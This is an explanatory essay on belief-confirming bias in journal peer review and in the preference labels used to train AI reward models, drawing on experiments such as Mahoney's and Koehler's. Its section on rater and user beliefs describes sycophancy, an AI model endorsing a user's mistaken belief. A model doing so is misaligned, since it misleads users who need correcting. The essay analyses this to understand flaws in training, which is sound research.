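# Belief-confirming bias in peer review and in the preference labels used to train AI

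## Peer review and preference labeling as two kinds of judgment

In peer review, specialists judge a manuscript before a scholarly journal's editor decides whether to publish it. In preference labeling, people (or sometimes other AI models) compare a language model's answers so that developers can train the model toward the answers the evaluators prefer. The two jobs differ greatly day to day, but in both, an evaluator judges the quality of work that reaches a conclusion. If the evaluator already has an opinion about that conclusion, the rating may reflect the opinion as well as the work. A *belief-confirming rating* is higher than work of the same quality would otherwise get, because the conclusion agrees with what the evaluator already believes.

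Psychologists have studied belief-confirming bias among journal referees for decades. Mahoney (1977) reported in *Publication Prejudices* that referees were biased against manuscripts whose results went against their own theoretical outlook. How much of this bias carries over to preference labels depends on what referees and labelers each do.

### The referee's task

An editor sends the manuscript to a few reviewers who know the field. *Guidelines for Reviewers*, from the large general science journal PLOS ONE, tells them to accept only if they have the knowledge, time and objectivity for an unbiased assessment. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, sets the same condition in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017). It also lists intellectual, political and religious interests, as well as financial ones, among those reviewers should declare.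 On a strict reading, anyone with a favorite theory at stake should declare it, and that would include many of the people best able to judge the paper.

The referee then fills in a form and writes a report. On Mahoney's form, which is fairly typical, referees rated the manuscript's topic relevance, methodology, data presentation, discussion and overall scientific contribution, each on a four-point scale from poor to good. They then recommended accepting it, accepting it with minor or major revisions, or rejecting it. PLOS ONE's form has a few questions with drop-down answers, followed by a free-text review that goes to the author. COPE wants criticism to be specific and backed by evidence, and the recommendation to match the comments. The referee only advises. PLOS ONE's editors make the decision and do not have to follow the majority of referees.

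Mahoney's form has a separate line for methodology because the quality of a method doesn't depend on its results. If a trial assigns 200 patients at random to a drug or a placebo, the randomization is equally sound whether or not the drug works, since the researchers settled the procedure before anyone knew the outcome. Mahoney applied this to refereeing, arguing that if the question is relevant and the method adequate, the results should interest scientists whatever they show. He also argued, following Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting theories, that a failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. A practical worry is that if referees grade methods by results, journals will fill up with findings that match what the referees already believed, and the next generation of referees will read those journals.

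Referees still need to read the results section. PLOS ONE requires that the data support the conclusions, and a referee can't check that without looking at both. The referee should judge whether the conclusion follows from the data, regardless of whether it is welcome. The journal partly spells this out in a one-page sheet, where it tells evaluators to disregard novelty and states that negative, null and replication studies are all acceptable. Mahoney was a little less strict, allowing writing style and suggested conclusions to count for something as long as they counted for less than relevance and method.

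### How a preference label comes about

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they could write one.

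A preference label records one such comparison, in which a rater judged one response to a prompt better than another. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues took prompts that real users had typed to chatbots and had two different models answer each. Three to five raters then independently placed each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for cases where neither response was valid. Each rater justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters could use a search engine to check facts but could not consult a chatbot. They were also instructed to score each response separately for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness.

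For each comparison, the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the comparison if those three were still too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. Agreement in the finished data is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but some of that comes from the filtering, which matters for anyone who wants to study the raters. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had four annotators judge the same 100 items and found only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.47. The two statistics are not quite the same and the tasks differed, so the gap is only indicative.

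Raters do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The term "preference" also covers judgments made on different grounds. That study asked participants to pick the answer they would prefer to receive, which comes close to inviting them to use their own taste, whereas the HelpSteer3 guidelines start from correctness.

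Lambert notes that even when raters use a graded scale, developers usually reduce the label to a binary signal of which response won. He also points out that the winning response need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternative and sometimes both are wrong.

AI models now do some of the preference labeling because they are far cheaper than people. Lambert reports that AI-made preference data is about as good as human data in academic comparisons, yet the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories have not made public how they mix the two.

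### From choices to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that turns its internal representation of a prompt and a response into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

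$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, since the developers have the choices and want the scores. For each labeled pair, a computer calculates the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model's internal weights to raise that probability. (Formally, it minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs.) After many thousands of pairs, the model can score responses that no rater has seen. The formula has no term for why a rater preferred A, so a preference for A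 counts the same whether it came from better evidence, a friendlier tone or a conclusion the rater happened to like.

In the last step, developers use the scores to train the language model. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting version, because the score only approximates what they want. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same labels.

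When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly reward the model for being right instead of using preference labels. They use preference labels mainly for other tasks, including most questions on which people hold opinions.

### The rater's belief, the user's belief and the truth

A rater who picks the agreeable answer may be agreeing with the user's belief, the rater's own belief, or the facts, and these are easy to confuse. Imagine that a user writes, "I'm making a leaflet on how spicy food causes stomach ulcers. Can you explain the process in a paragraph?" The user blames spicy food, while the rater grew up hearing that ulcers come from stress and still thinks so. In fact, most ulcers come from infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* or from anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen.

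A rater might see any two of three responses. The chili answer writes the paragraph as the user requested, the stress answer gives a wrong correction, and the bacteria answer gives the right one. What we can infer from the rater's choice depends on which two they see.

- **Chili against bacteria.** This is a *mixed pair*: one response agrees with the user's stated view and the other corrects it. If the rater picks chili, the rater's own belief about the cause cannot be the reason, since neither response matches it. Perhaps the rater was being polite on the user's behalf, or simply liked a response that did what the user asked.
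- **Stress against bacteria.** Both responses contradict the user. A rater who picks stress because it sounds right is showing *self-agreement*, a preference for the response that matches the rater's own belief.
- **Chili against stress.** Both are wrong about the usual cause, so the label can record whose error won and very little about the truth.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same distinction between the first two cases. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may favor the response because it feels supportive or saves the user's face, while another rater may favor it because they hold the same misconception. If the rater in the example also blamed spicy food, a vote for chili over bacteria would fit both explanations equally well, so that label alone could not distinguish them.

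*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to endorse what the user says or believes when the user needs correcting. It concerns only the user's belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes it as a relation between the content of the prompt and the content of the response, so an investigator can look for it in a transcript without knowing anything about the rater. Self-agreement is harder to see. The HelpSteer3 raters left scores and a sentence or two of justification, and a rater's own theory of ulcers would appear there only if the rater mentioned it.

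Sometimes the user and the rater are the same person. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses to it, and credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. If the same person does both, the user's belief is also the rater's belief, and no analysis of those labels alone can separate the two.

### Where the two tasks differ

Reviewers and raters differ most obviously in expertise. A journal looks for reviewers who work on the manuscript's subject. Wang and colleagues were strict by the standards of labeling, requiring a relevant degree for science prompts and software engineering experience for code. But they had no such requirement for the general prompts, which made up 46% of their data, and even a rater with a biology degree may have no specialist knowledge of ulcers.

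Referees also spend far longer on each judgment than raters do. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, surveyed reviewers and found that a first review took a median of four hours, with the middle half of respondents between three and six. Nearly nine in ten had never been compensated for reviewing. In the survey behind *The political economy of academic publishing*, Austrian social scientists reported an average of 7.35 hours. These are people's own estimates, but labeling is so much faster that the error hardly matters. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, logged trained annotators as they compared responses in short conversations, and the average judgment took 56 to 57 seconds. At that pace, a rater could make about 250 comparisons in four hours. Harder material takes longer. The annotators whom CH-Wang and colleagues timed needed 419 seconds, about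 seven minutes, to rank two long responses to deliberately difficult questions. With only a minute, a rater will often have to go by what already seems true, while a referee has time to look it up.

A referee also gives one manuscript an absolute mark, while a preference labeler chooses between two responses. A harsh referee marks everything down, but a labeler's harshness doesn't affect the choice because it applies equally to both responses. A leaning toward one conclusion does affect the choice when only one response reaches that conclusion. If the responses are otherwise close, a slight leaning is enough to decide the winner, and reducing the label to a binary signal removes any record that the choice was close. Close judgments are already unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded its "slightly better" judgments from its model tests because raters repeated them so inconsistently.

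A referee also has to give detailed reasons to an editor, who can compare them with the manuscript, while a rater may record only a preference. Collecting raters' reasons can take much longer than collecting their preferences. When He and colleagues had annotators talk through their decisions afterwards, the explanation took about five times as long as the judgment. But CH-Wang and colleagues found that having annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked, and tick reasons for each, added only 9% to the time, probably because their annotators were already reading closely. Raters who judge quickly may have few reasons to report.

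A study's method is separate from its result, so an editor can sensibly ask a referee to grade the method as if the result had gone the other way. The same instruction would make no sense for a rater comparing AI answers, because an answer's conclusion is part of its quality. An answer that blames ulcers on spicy food is worse for doing so, and a rater who overlooked this would be doing the job badly. But to judge whether an answer is correct, the rater has to rely on some belief about what is correct, usually their own. When that belief is true, favoring the answer that matches it is accurate labeling. It becomes a bias when the belief is false, when the question has no settled answer, or when the rater is supposed to grade something other than the conclusion.

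That last situation is fairly common. People ask chatbots to summarize a study, find the weak step in an argument, or make the best case for a policy they oppose. A summary of a drug trial can be faithful whether or not the drug worked, so the referee's rule applies to the rater almost unchanged here.

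## What reviewers did when only the results changed

Mahoney tested whether referees judge a method the same way regardless of its results. He wrote one manuscript with several different endings and mailed the versions to people who thought they were doing an ordinary review. He chose 75 reviewers from the 1974 guest-reviewer list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which strongly promoted behaviorist psychology, and randomly assigned them to five groups of 15. He told them the paper was for a volume on current issues in behavior modification, asked them to apply the journal's usual criteria, and gave them 45 days. Sixty-seven returned a review.

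### One manuscript with five endings

The paper was about a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s. Behaviorists recommended changing behavior with rewards, such as prizes for children who do well in class. Their critics said that a child who gets prizes for an activity may stop valuing it for its own sake and lose interest once the prizes end. Almost all behaviorists denied this, and they often argued that rewards increase interest.

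Mahoney made up an experiment on whether rewards reduce children's interest in an activity. Preschool children could play with wooden puzzles or with books. After a two-week baseline, one group spent four weeks winning toys for doing better at the puzzles. An exposure group had the same puzzles and books but no toys to win, and a control group had neither activity. After a six-week break, all the children could choose either activity for another four weeks, without prizes. If the critics were right, the children who had won toys would now be less interested in the puzzles.

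Referees saw the results in tables and a graph with three curves. In the positive version, which suited behaviorists, Mahoney labeled curve A "Reinforcement" and curve C "Exposure". For the negative version, he swapped those two labels and the matching data. The curves stayed the same, so neither version had noisier data or a smaller effect that would justify calling its results weaker.

Another group of referees received only the introduction and the method. Mahoney told them that the authors were still preparing the rest and that the editor would judge it separately. The remaining two groups received ambiguous results, in which one curve was higher but falling, so the interpretation depended on whether a referee looked at its height or its slope. These manuscripts also had a discussion section. One version argued that reward had done no harm, and the other argued that it had. The introduction,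 method and bibliography were identical throughout, and an associate editor of the journal had approved the introduction and method beforehand.

Mahoney scored the four steps of each scale on his form as 0, 2, 4 and 6. On the method scale, 2 meant marginal and 4 meant adequate. On the recommendation scale, 2 meant acceptance with major revisions and 4 meant acceptance with minor revisions.

| Version | Reviews | Topic relevance | Method | Data presentation | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
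|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 12 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Negative results | 14 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 5.1 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, discussion favors behaviorists | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, discussion favors critics | 14 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The method was the same in every row. Referees rated it slightly better than adequate when it produced a result they presumably liked, and slightly better than marginal when it produced the opposite result. Ratings of the data and the scientific contribution were lower by about as much for the negative version. Ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed, so the referees of the negative version were not simply harsher about everything. Their comments were still harsh. One found so many problems that it was difficult to know where to begin,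 while a referee of the positive version called it "a very fine study".

The version without results works as a rough baseline, because those referees had no outcome to like or dislike. Their average for the method, 3.4, lies about midway between the other two. That would fit a bonus for welcome results as well as a penalty for unwelcome ones, but with so few referees neither half of the gap stands out from chance. They also recommended the paper as warmly as the referees of the positive version did, and they gave it the highest average for scientific contribution, although it had not yet contributed any findings. (Results-blind review, in which referees judge a study before seeing its results, builds on the same idea.)

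Agreement with the referees' views doesn't explain their responses to the mixed versions as easily. Referees mostly rejected these versions whichever way the discussion leaned. The version whose discussion favored behaviorists did slightly worse, although that difference was within chance. A conclusion the referees agreed with apparently didn't help a manuscript when the data didn't support it. Referees also rated the method about as low in the mixed versions as in the negative one. They rated it above adequate only when the results were clear and supported their views.

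### An accidental test of how closely referees read

Mahoney had overlooked a typing error in the manuscript. The method section described dividing eight children evenly by threes, which is impossible, and the results listed data for twelve. The problem was pointed out by 3 of the 12 referees who read the positive version (25%) and 10 of the 14 who read the negative version (71.4%). Referees who saw no results could notice only the first contradiction, and 5 of 14 pointed it out. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on how scientists evaluate research, Boudreau (2026) describes the error as deliberate and puts the figure for the positive version at about 31%, but Mahoney reported an accident and 25%.

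Referees may well look harder for faults when they dislike a result, but Mahoney could count only the errors they mentioned. A referee who is about to recommend acceptance might notice a typo and not mention it. Boudreau raises the same difficulty about a later test at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors planted 10 major errors in a fake manuscript and the reviewers failed to report 68% of them. He treats the number of errors reported as a lower bound on the number detected.

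Judging the paper harshly didn't by itself lead Mahoney's referees to point out its contradiction. Those who read mixed results with a discussion favoring the critics gave the paper a low recommendation, but only 4 of the 14 mentioned the contradiction, barely a higher share than among readers of the positive version. When the discussion of the mixed results favored behaviorists, 7 of 13 mentioned it.

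### How little the referees agreed

Referees who read the same version barely agreed with each other. Mahoney measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when referees give identical marks and close to 0 when marks for the same manuscript are no more alike than marks for different ones. The correlation was .03 for the method and .30 for the overall recommendation. When he asked the referees to predict how well they would agree, their average guess was .69 for the method and .72 for the recommendation.

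Boudreau argues that experts with different training notice different features of a study, so some disagreement is normal and doesn't necessarily indicate bias or carelessness. That seems right for frontier research, but agreement of .03 on the method is remarkably low for a standard behavioral experiment with three groups. An author would have learned almost nothing about a second referee's view of the method from the first referee's mark.

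Each referee's own ratings, in contrast, were highly consistent with one another. Among those who read positive or negative results, the method rating and the recommendation correlated at .94, so high that the method rating can hardly have been a separate judgment. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating. The correlation alone can't establish whether referees' opinions of the method led to their recommendations or the reverse.

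### What 26 reviews from one camp can establish

The study's famous comparison of positive and negative results is based on 26 reviews. Method ratings differed by 1.8 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology but very imprecise. A test for any difference in method ratings among the five groups fell well short of significance (F = 1.35). Mahoney had planned the direct comparison of positive with negative results in advance, so he was entitled to run it on its own, and a test across five groups can easily miss one real difference. But the direct comparison only just reached significance (t = 2.06, p < .05).

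Mahoney's confidence interval makes the result look safer than it was. He printed 0.34 to 3.78 for the gap in method ratings, which is centered on the t value, 2.06, instead of the gap itself, 1.8. All his other intervals contain the same error. Centered correctly, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 on a six-point scale, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

The finding about the typing error is just as fragile. If one more referee of the positive version had mentioned the error, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Mahoney found significant gaps on data presentation, scientific contribution and recommendation as well as on method, but each referee's marks were so closely correlated that these are not four independent confirmations.

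Boudreau's main objection is that, in groups this small, the differences could have arisen because some groups happened to get more lenient referees, and Mahoney published no comparison of the groups' makeup. The referees were assigned at random, and a significance test already allows for chance imbalances, so this is the small-sample objection again. Still, p < .05 in a single small experiment gives little protection against such imbalances. Boudreau, who found 52 published experiments on working review systems, calls Mahoney's "an important conceptual precursor rather than a precise causal estimate", which seems fair.

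More referees would fix the imprecision but not the other weakness, which is that Mahoney recruited from only one side of the dispute. He inferred his referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. Boudreau points out that some of them may have found the contrary result more appealing. At least one referee in the no-results group seems to have felt that way, writing that the study would merit publication only if the rewarded children did worse afterwards. But if agreement was driving the ratings, such dissenters would have narrowed the gap, so they can't explain it.

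Referees may also have marked the negative version down for reasons unrelated to their camp. The idea that winning toys makes children less interested in puzzles may have been less plausible in light of earlier research, or it may have called for tighter controls than the opposite finding did. In either case, psychologists who opposed behaviorism might have marked the negative version down too. Mahoney had no such referees, so his experiment can't distinguish dislike of the result from reasonable doubt about it.

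### Experiments with both camps

A *crossed design* deals with this by giving both kinds of result to both kinds of believer. Suppose parapsychologists, who investigate extrasensory perception (ESP) and mostly think it exists, and skeptics, who think it doesn't, all rate reports of ESP experiments. Let $R$ be the number of points that any evaluator adds when a report finds ESP instead of finding none, whatever that evaluator believes. Let $A$ be the number of points an evaluator adds when a report agrees with them instead of disagreeing. Then the two camps will show different gaps between reports that find ESP and reports that don't:

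$$\text{parapsychologists' gap} = R + A \qquad\qquad \text{skeptics' gap} = R - A$$

Half the difference between the two gaps is $A$, the *agreement effect*. Suppose parapsychologists rate the favorable report 1.5 points higher than the unfavorable one, and skeptics rate it 0.5 points lower. The agreement effect is then 1 point, and the remaining half point of the parapsychologists' gap is the effect of favorable results in general. A researcher who tests only one camp gets the sum of the two effects and can't separate them. Mahoney's 1.8 points are such a sum.

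In two experiments published in 1993, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler found that people rated research as better when its results agreed with what they already believed. One experiment tested 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, and the other tested practicing scientists on both sides of the dispute over ESP. Among the students, this agreement effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs, as one would expect if belief were responsible. A defect in one set of results would be hard to reconcile with that pattern.

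For the second experiment, Koehler took names from parapsychological and skeptical organizations. He mailed materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% and 30% replied (roughly 74 and 39 people), according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the study. Each respondent judged a hypothetical "ganzfeld" experiment, a standard ESP test in which a sender tries to transmit information to a receiver in another place. Koehler varied whether the experiment found ESP and, separately, how good it was, by changing the randomization, the separation of sender from receiver, and whether the judges were blind to the right answer. The respondents answered nine questions on seven-point scales and then wrote comments.

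Both camps favored the reports that agreed with them. Skeptics did so somewhat more, but the difference was significant only at p < .10, which is too weak to conclude that skeptics are more biased.

Another explanation also fits the algebra. If everyone, including parapsychologists, found a report of no ESP slightly easier to believe, $R$ would be negative, and the skeptics' gap would be larger even if the agreement effect were the same in both groups.

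Most of the written comments were critical, and the well-designed experiments did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. Skeptics, however, criticized the good design less than the bad one, while parapsychologists criticized both equally. Yet the skeptics' ratings also followed the results a little more closely than the parapsychologists' did, so an evaluator can apparently be sensitive to quality and biased by the conclusion at the same time.

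Abramowitz et al. published a controlled experiment on journal reviewing in 1975, and it already had the crossed design, though Mahoney believed that his own experiment was the first. They sent more and less politically liberal reviewers a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists and nonactivists. Its two versions were identical except that the words for activists and nonactivists were swapped throughout the results and discussion. Only some of the reviewers specialized in the area, and all of them thought they were helping to test a new evaluation form.

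Abramowitz et al. found that reviewers' politics sometimes affected their verdict on whether the paper deserved publication, but had largely no effect on their ratings of specific criteria of scientific quality. In both of Koehler's experiments, agreement with the rater's beliefs likewise affected general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, more than narrow ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Mahoney's method rating fits this pattern too, since his referees gave the whole method a single mark and didn't rate the randomization or the control group separately. A preference label is also usually an overall verdict, so if the pattern carries over, a rater's beliefs would affect it more than they would a narrow judgment.

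Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants what they expected a study to find before letting them read the report. Participants whose belief the report confirmed rated its methodology more positively and its findings as more obvious, important and interesting. Adding an explanation of the findings affected how obvious and interesting they seemed but did not affect the methodology ratings. Asking participants directly meant the researchers did not have to infer beliefs from a journal or a mailing list, but this was a reading exercise and nobody's publication was at stake. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, presented their work as further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology.

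Even a crossed design can't assign beliefs at random. Parapsychologists and skeptics also differ in what they have read, whom they work with, and what they stand to lose if ESP doesn't exist. Abramowitz et al. suspected that ego involvement, a personal stake in the answer, contributes to the bias. A crossed design rules out the possibility that both camps simply consider the same result worse, but it can't show which difference between the camps explains their ratings.

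### The separate preference for studies that find something

In Mahoney's experiment, "positive" meant favorable to behaviorists, and the negative version reported an equally large effect in the opposite direction. In medicine and economics, a positive result usually means the researchers found an effect rather than none. *Positive-outcome bias* is a preference for studies that report an effect, whatever the evaluator believes. It can produce the same lower method ratings and missed errors as an agreement effect, so people often cite experiments on the two together.

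The best-known trial of positive-outcome bias is by Emerson and colleagues (2010). They randomly assigned 238 reviewers for two orthopedic journals to one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, and 210 returned reviews. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), the versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference.

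The manuscript described a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. Every patient supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half then continued on antibiotics for 24 hours. Seth Leopold, who presented the researchers' work at a congress, explained in Science News' *Journal bias* that they chose this question because surgeons were still debating it and either answer would matter to patients. The researchers also planted five errors in the same places in both versions.

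Reviewers recommended publication of the positive version in 97.3% of cases and of the no-difference version in 80.0%. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave them an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. They also caught fewer errors in the positive version, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85. This comparison had eight times as many reviews as Mahoney's central one, so the differences are much harder to attribute to chance (p < .001 for the recommendations and the errors, and p = .005 for the methods scores).

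The effect on recommendations differed between the two journals. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the no-difference version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, which was not a significant difference. Reviewers were lenient with both versions. Even in the no-difference version, they reported fewer than one of the five errors on average, and a large majority at both journals still recommended publishing it.

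Later tests have mostly found a smaller bias. For *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020), Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz added a dummy abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference they were organizing. The 127 reviewers who judged it scored the version with a statistically significant result about 1 point higher on a scale of 10 (p = .039). Whether the abstract described an original study or a replication made no difference. The researchers thought the bias was too small to much affect which abstracts the conference accepted.

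Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger and the keynote speaker at that conference, gives reasons in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* why this setting could have made the bias look larger or smaller than it is. A 300-word abstract gives reviewers little to judge except the result, which could exaggerate the bias. But the organizers and their colleagues were unusually keen on open science, and people who know about publication bias may go out of their way to be fair to a null result.

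Records of real submissions suggest at most a modest effect, but the estimate is very uncertain. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, researchers followed submitted manuscripts and compared publication rates for those with positive and negative results. After adjusting for study quality and other features, they estimated that positive results multiplied the odds of publication by 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That range is consistent with anything from no bias to a near doubling of the odds. The comparison is also observational, so the papers with positive results may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

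Economists, however, judge studies substantially more harshly when the results are null. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) had 480 researchers at leading economics departments each judge four short descriptions of studies. One described a study of $8,000 grants to low-income students in Texas. Some respondents read that the grants raised the share completing a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, others that they raised it by 1.1. The standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, was 2.9 in both cases. The two estimates were therefore equally precise, but only the larger one was statistically significant.

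Respondents gave the studies with null results a 14.1-point lower chance of publication and rated their quality about 0.37 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, so experience didn't seem to help. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers also rated null results about 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the precision was identical. Some of the penalty may therefore come from misjudging statistical precision. The response rate was only 3.4%. The publication figure is a forecast of what a journal would do, whereas the quality ratings are the respondents' own opinions.

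### What an expert forecast changed

Reviewers' beliefs need not have affected the results of any of the experiments on positive outcomes just described. Emerson and colleagues, for example, did not sort surgeons by what they thought about longer antibiotic treatment. If most of the surgeons already gave it, a result in its favor would have been welcome as well as positive, and the trial could not separate the two effects. The direct evidence on belief comes from Koehler, Abramowitz et al., and Masnick and Zimmerman. It includes far fewer practicing scientists than the evidence on positive outcomes, and Mahoney's result is consistent with it but adds little support.

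Chopra and colleagues tested one link between the two biases. They told some respondents what experts had predicted before the study, randomly varying whether the forecast was a sizable effect or practically none. If economists penalize null results because they clash with expectations, the penalty should shrink when experts predicted a null result. Instead, it was the same as when respondents saw no forecast, which suggests a dislike of null results that doesn't depend on surprise.

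Respondents rated a null result's chance of publication a further 6.3 points lower when the experts had predicted a large effect. Their own ratings of the study's quality did not clearly change (p = .615), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Respondents may have expected surprising null results to be harder to publish, even if they did not think less of the studies themselves. The forecast also showed only what other experts believed, so a respondent who expected the grants to fail could read that the experts disagreed and still expect failure.

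Belief can also differ from preference, since people sometimes hope for a result they don't expect. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants, in which political partisans judged the quality of research either before or after learning whether its results suited their side. The partisans' preferences and their prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently. These participants were not scientists reviewing for a journal, but the same distinction applies to Mahoney's behaviorists, who probably both believed in rewards and had careers that depended on them.

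## Why the same method gets a different mark

Experiments on reviewers compare the marks people gave, so they reveal little about what happens between reading a result and marking the method. Psychologists have studied that step mostly with students and paid survey participants, who resemble most AI raters more closely than journal referees do. Their work supports two explanations. People may look harder for faults when they dislike a conclusion, or they may form one overall impression that affects every rating they give.

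### Looking harder at an unwelcome conclusion

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment, published in 1979 as *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so neither side had the better method overall.

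The students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. In a crossed design, these differences imply an agreement effect of 2.45 points, plus about 0.65 points that both groups added when a study found deterrence.

The students first saw only a study's result and reported any change in their attitudes. They then read about its method, along with criticisms and replies, and reported again. After seeing only the result that capital punishment had a deterrent effect, even opponents said they had moved slightly toward supporting it (0.4 points). After reading the details, they said the study had moved them away from it (−0.9). They apparently resisted the finding only once they had a method to criticize.

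Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading the same mixed evidence drove the two camps further apart, but this claim has held up less well. They asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring those attitudes before and after, and they had no comparison group that read something else. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged the evidence. They also found polarization in how people said their views on capital punishment had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people only occasionally moved from a moderate position to an extreme one. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, noted that several attempts to find polarization with before-and-after measures had failed, although they did find it among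 participants with strong views or good political knowledge. The gap in quality ratings, which is the finding that matters for peer review and labeling, has been much easier to reproduce.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed an explanation for that gap. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits them, the reader more or less accepts it. If it clashes, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against it, and what they find lowers their rating. This account predicts that people will spend longer on unwelcome arguments and have more to say about them, most of it critical. A simpler theory, that people just know more arguments for their own side, predicts that they would have about equally much to say about welcome and unwelcome arguments, because they would bring the same knowledge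 to both.

To test this, Edwards and Smith had 54 University of Michigan undergraduates rate 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argued for keeping the death penalty because an executed person will never commit another crime. The instructions defined strength as how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and reminded students that agreeing with an argument was different from finding it strong. On five of the seven issues, students still rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones, and they took significantly longer to read them. (The exceptions were the death sentence for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers.)

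The students then had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion listed more counterarguments. They wrote these lists after giving their ratings, so some of the thoughts may be attempts to justify those ratings. The reading times are better evidence because the computer recorded them before the students had any rating to justify.

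In two studies with 262 students, Taber and Lodge used more provocative material, taken from real interest groups and political parties. They asked the students to set their feelings aside and rate eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action fairly. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with stronger views or more political knowledge spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25–50% more time. The least knowledgeable third mostly showed little bias in their ratings, perhaps because finding flaws in an argument takes knowledge. Hiring better-informed raters might therefore not reduce the bias, although knowing a lot about politics is different from being an expert on the question being judged.

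Taber and Lodge let students choose which arguments to read, with each argument labeled by source. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Raters who check facts with a search engine make a similar choice about what to read.

### One impression behind several ratings

A reader who finds a flaw in how a study assigned its patients has reason to lower the mark for its method, but not the mark for how well it was explained. The halo effect that Mahoney suspected among his referees would lower both.

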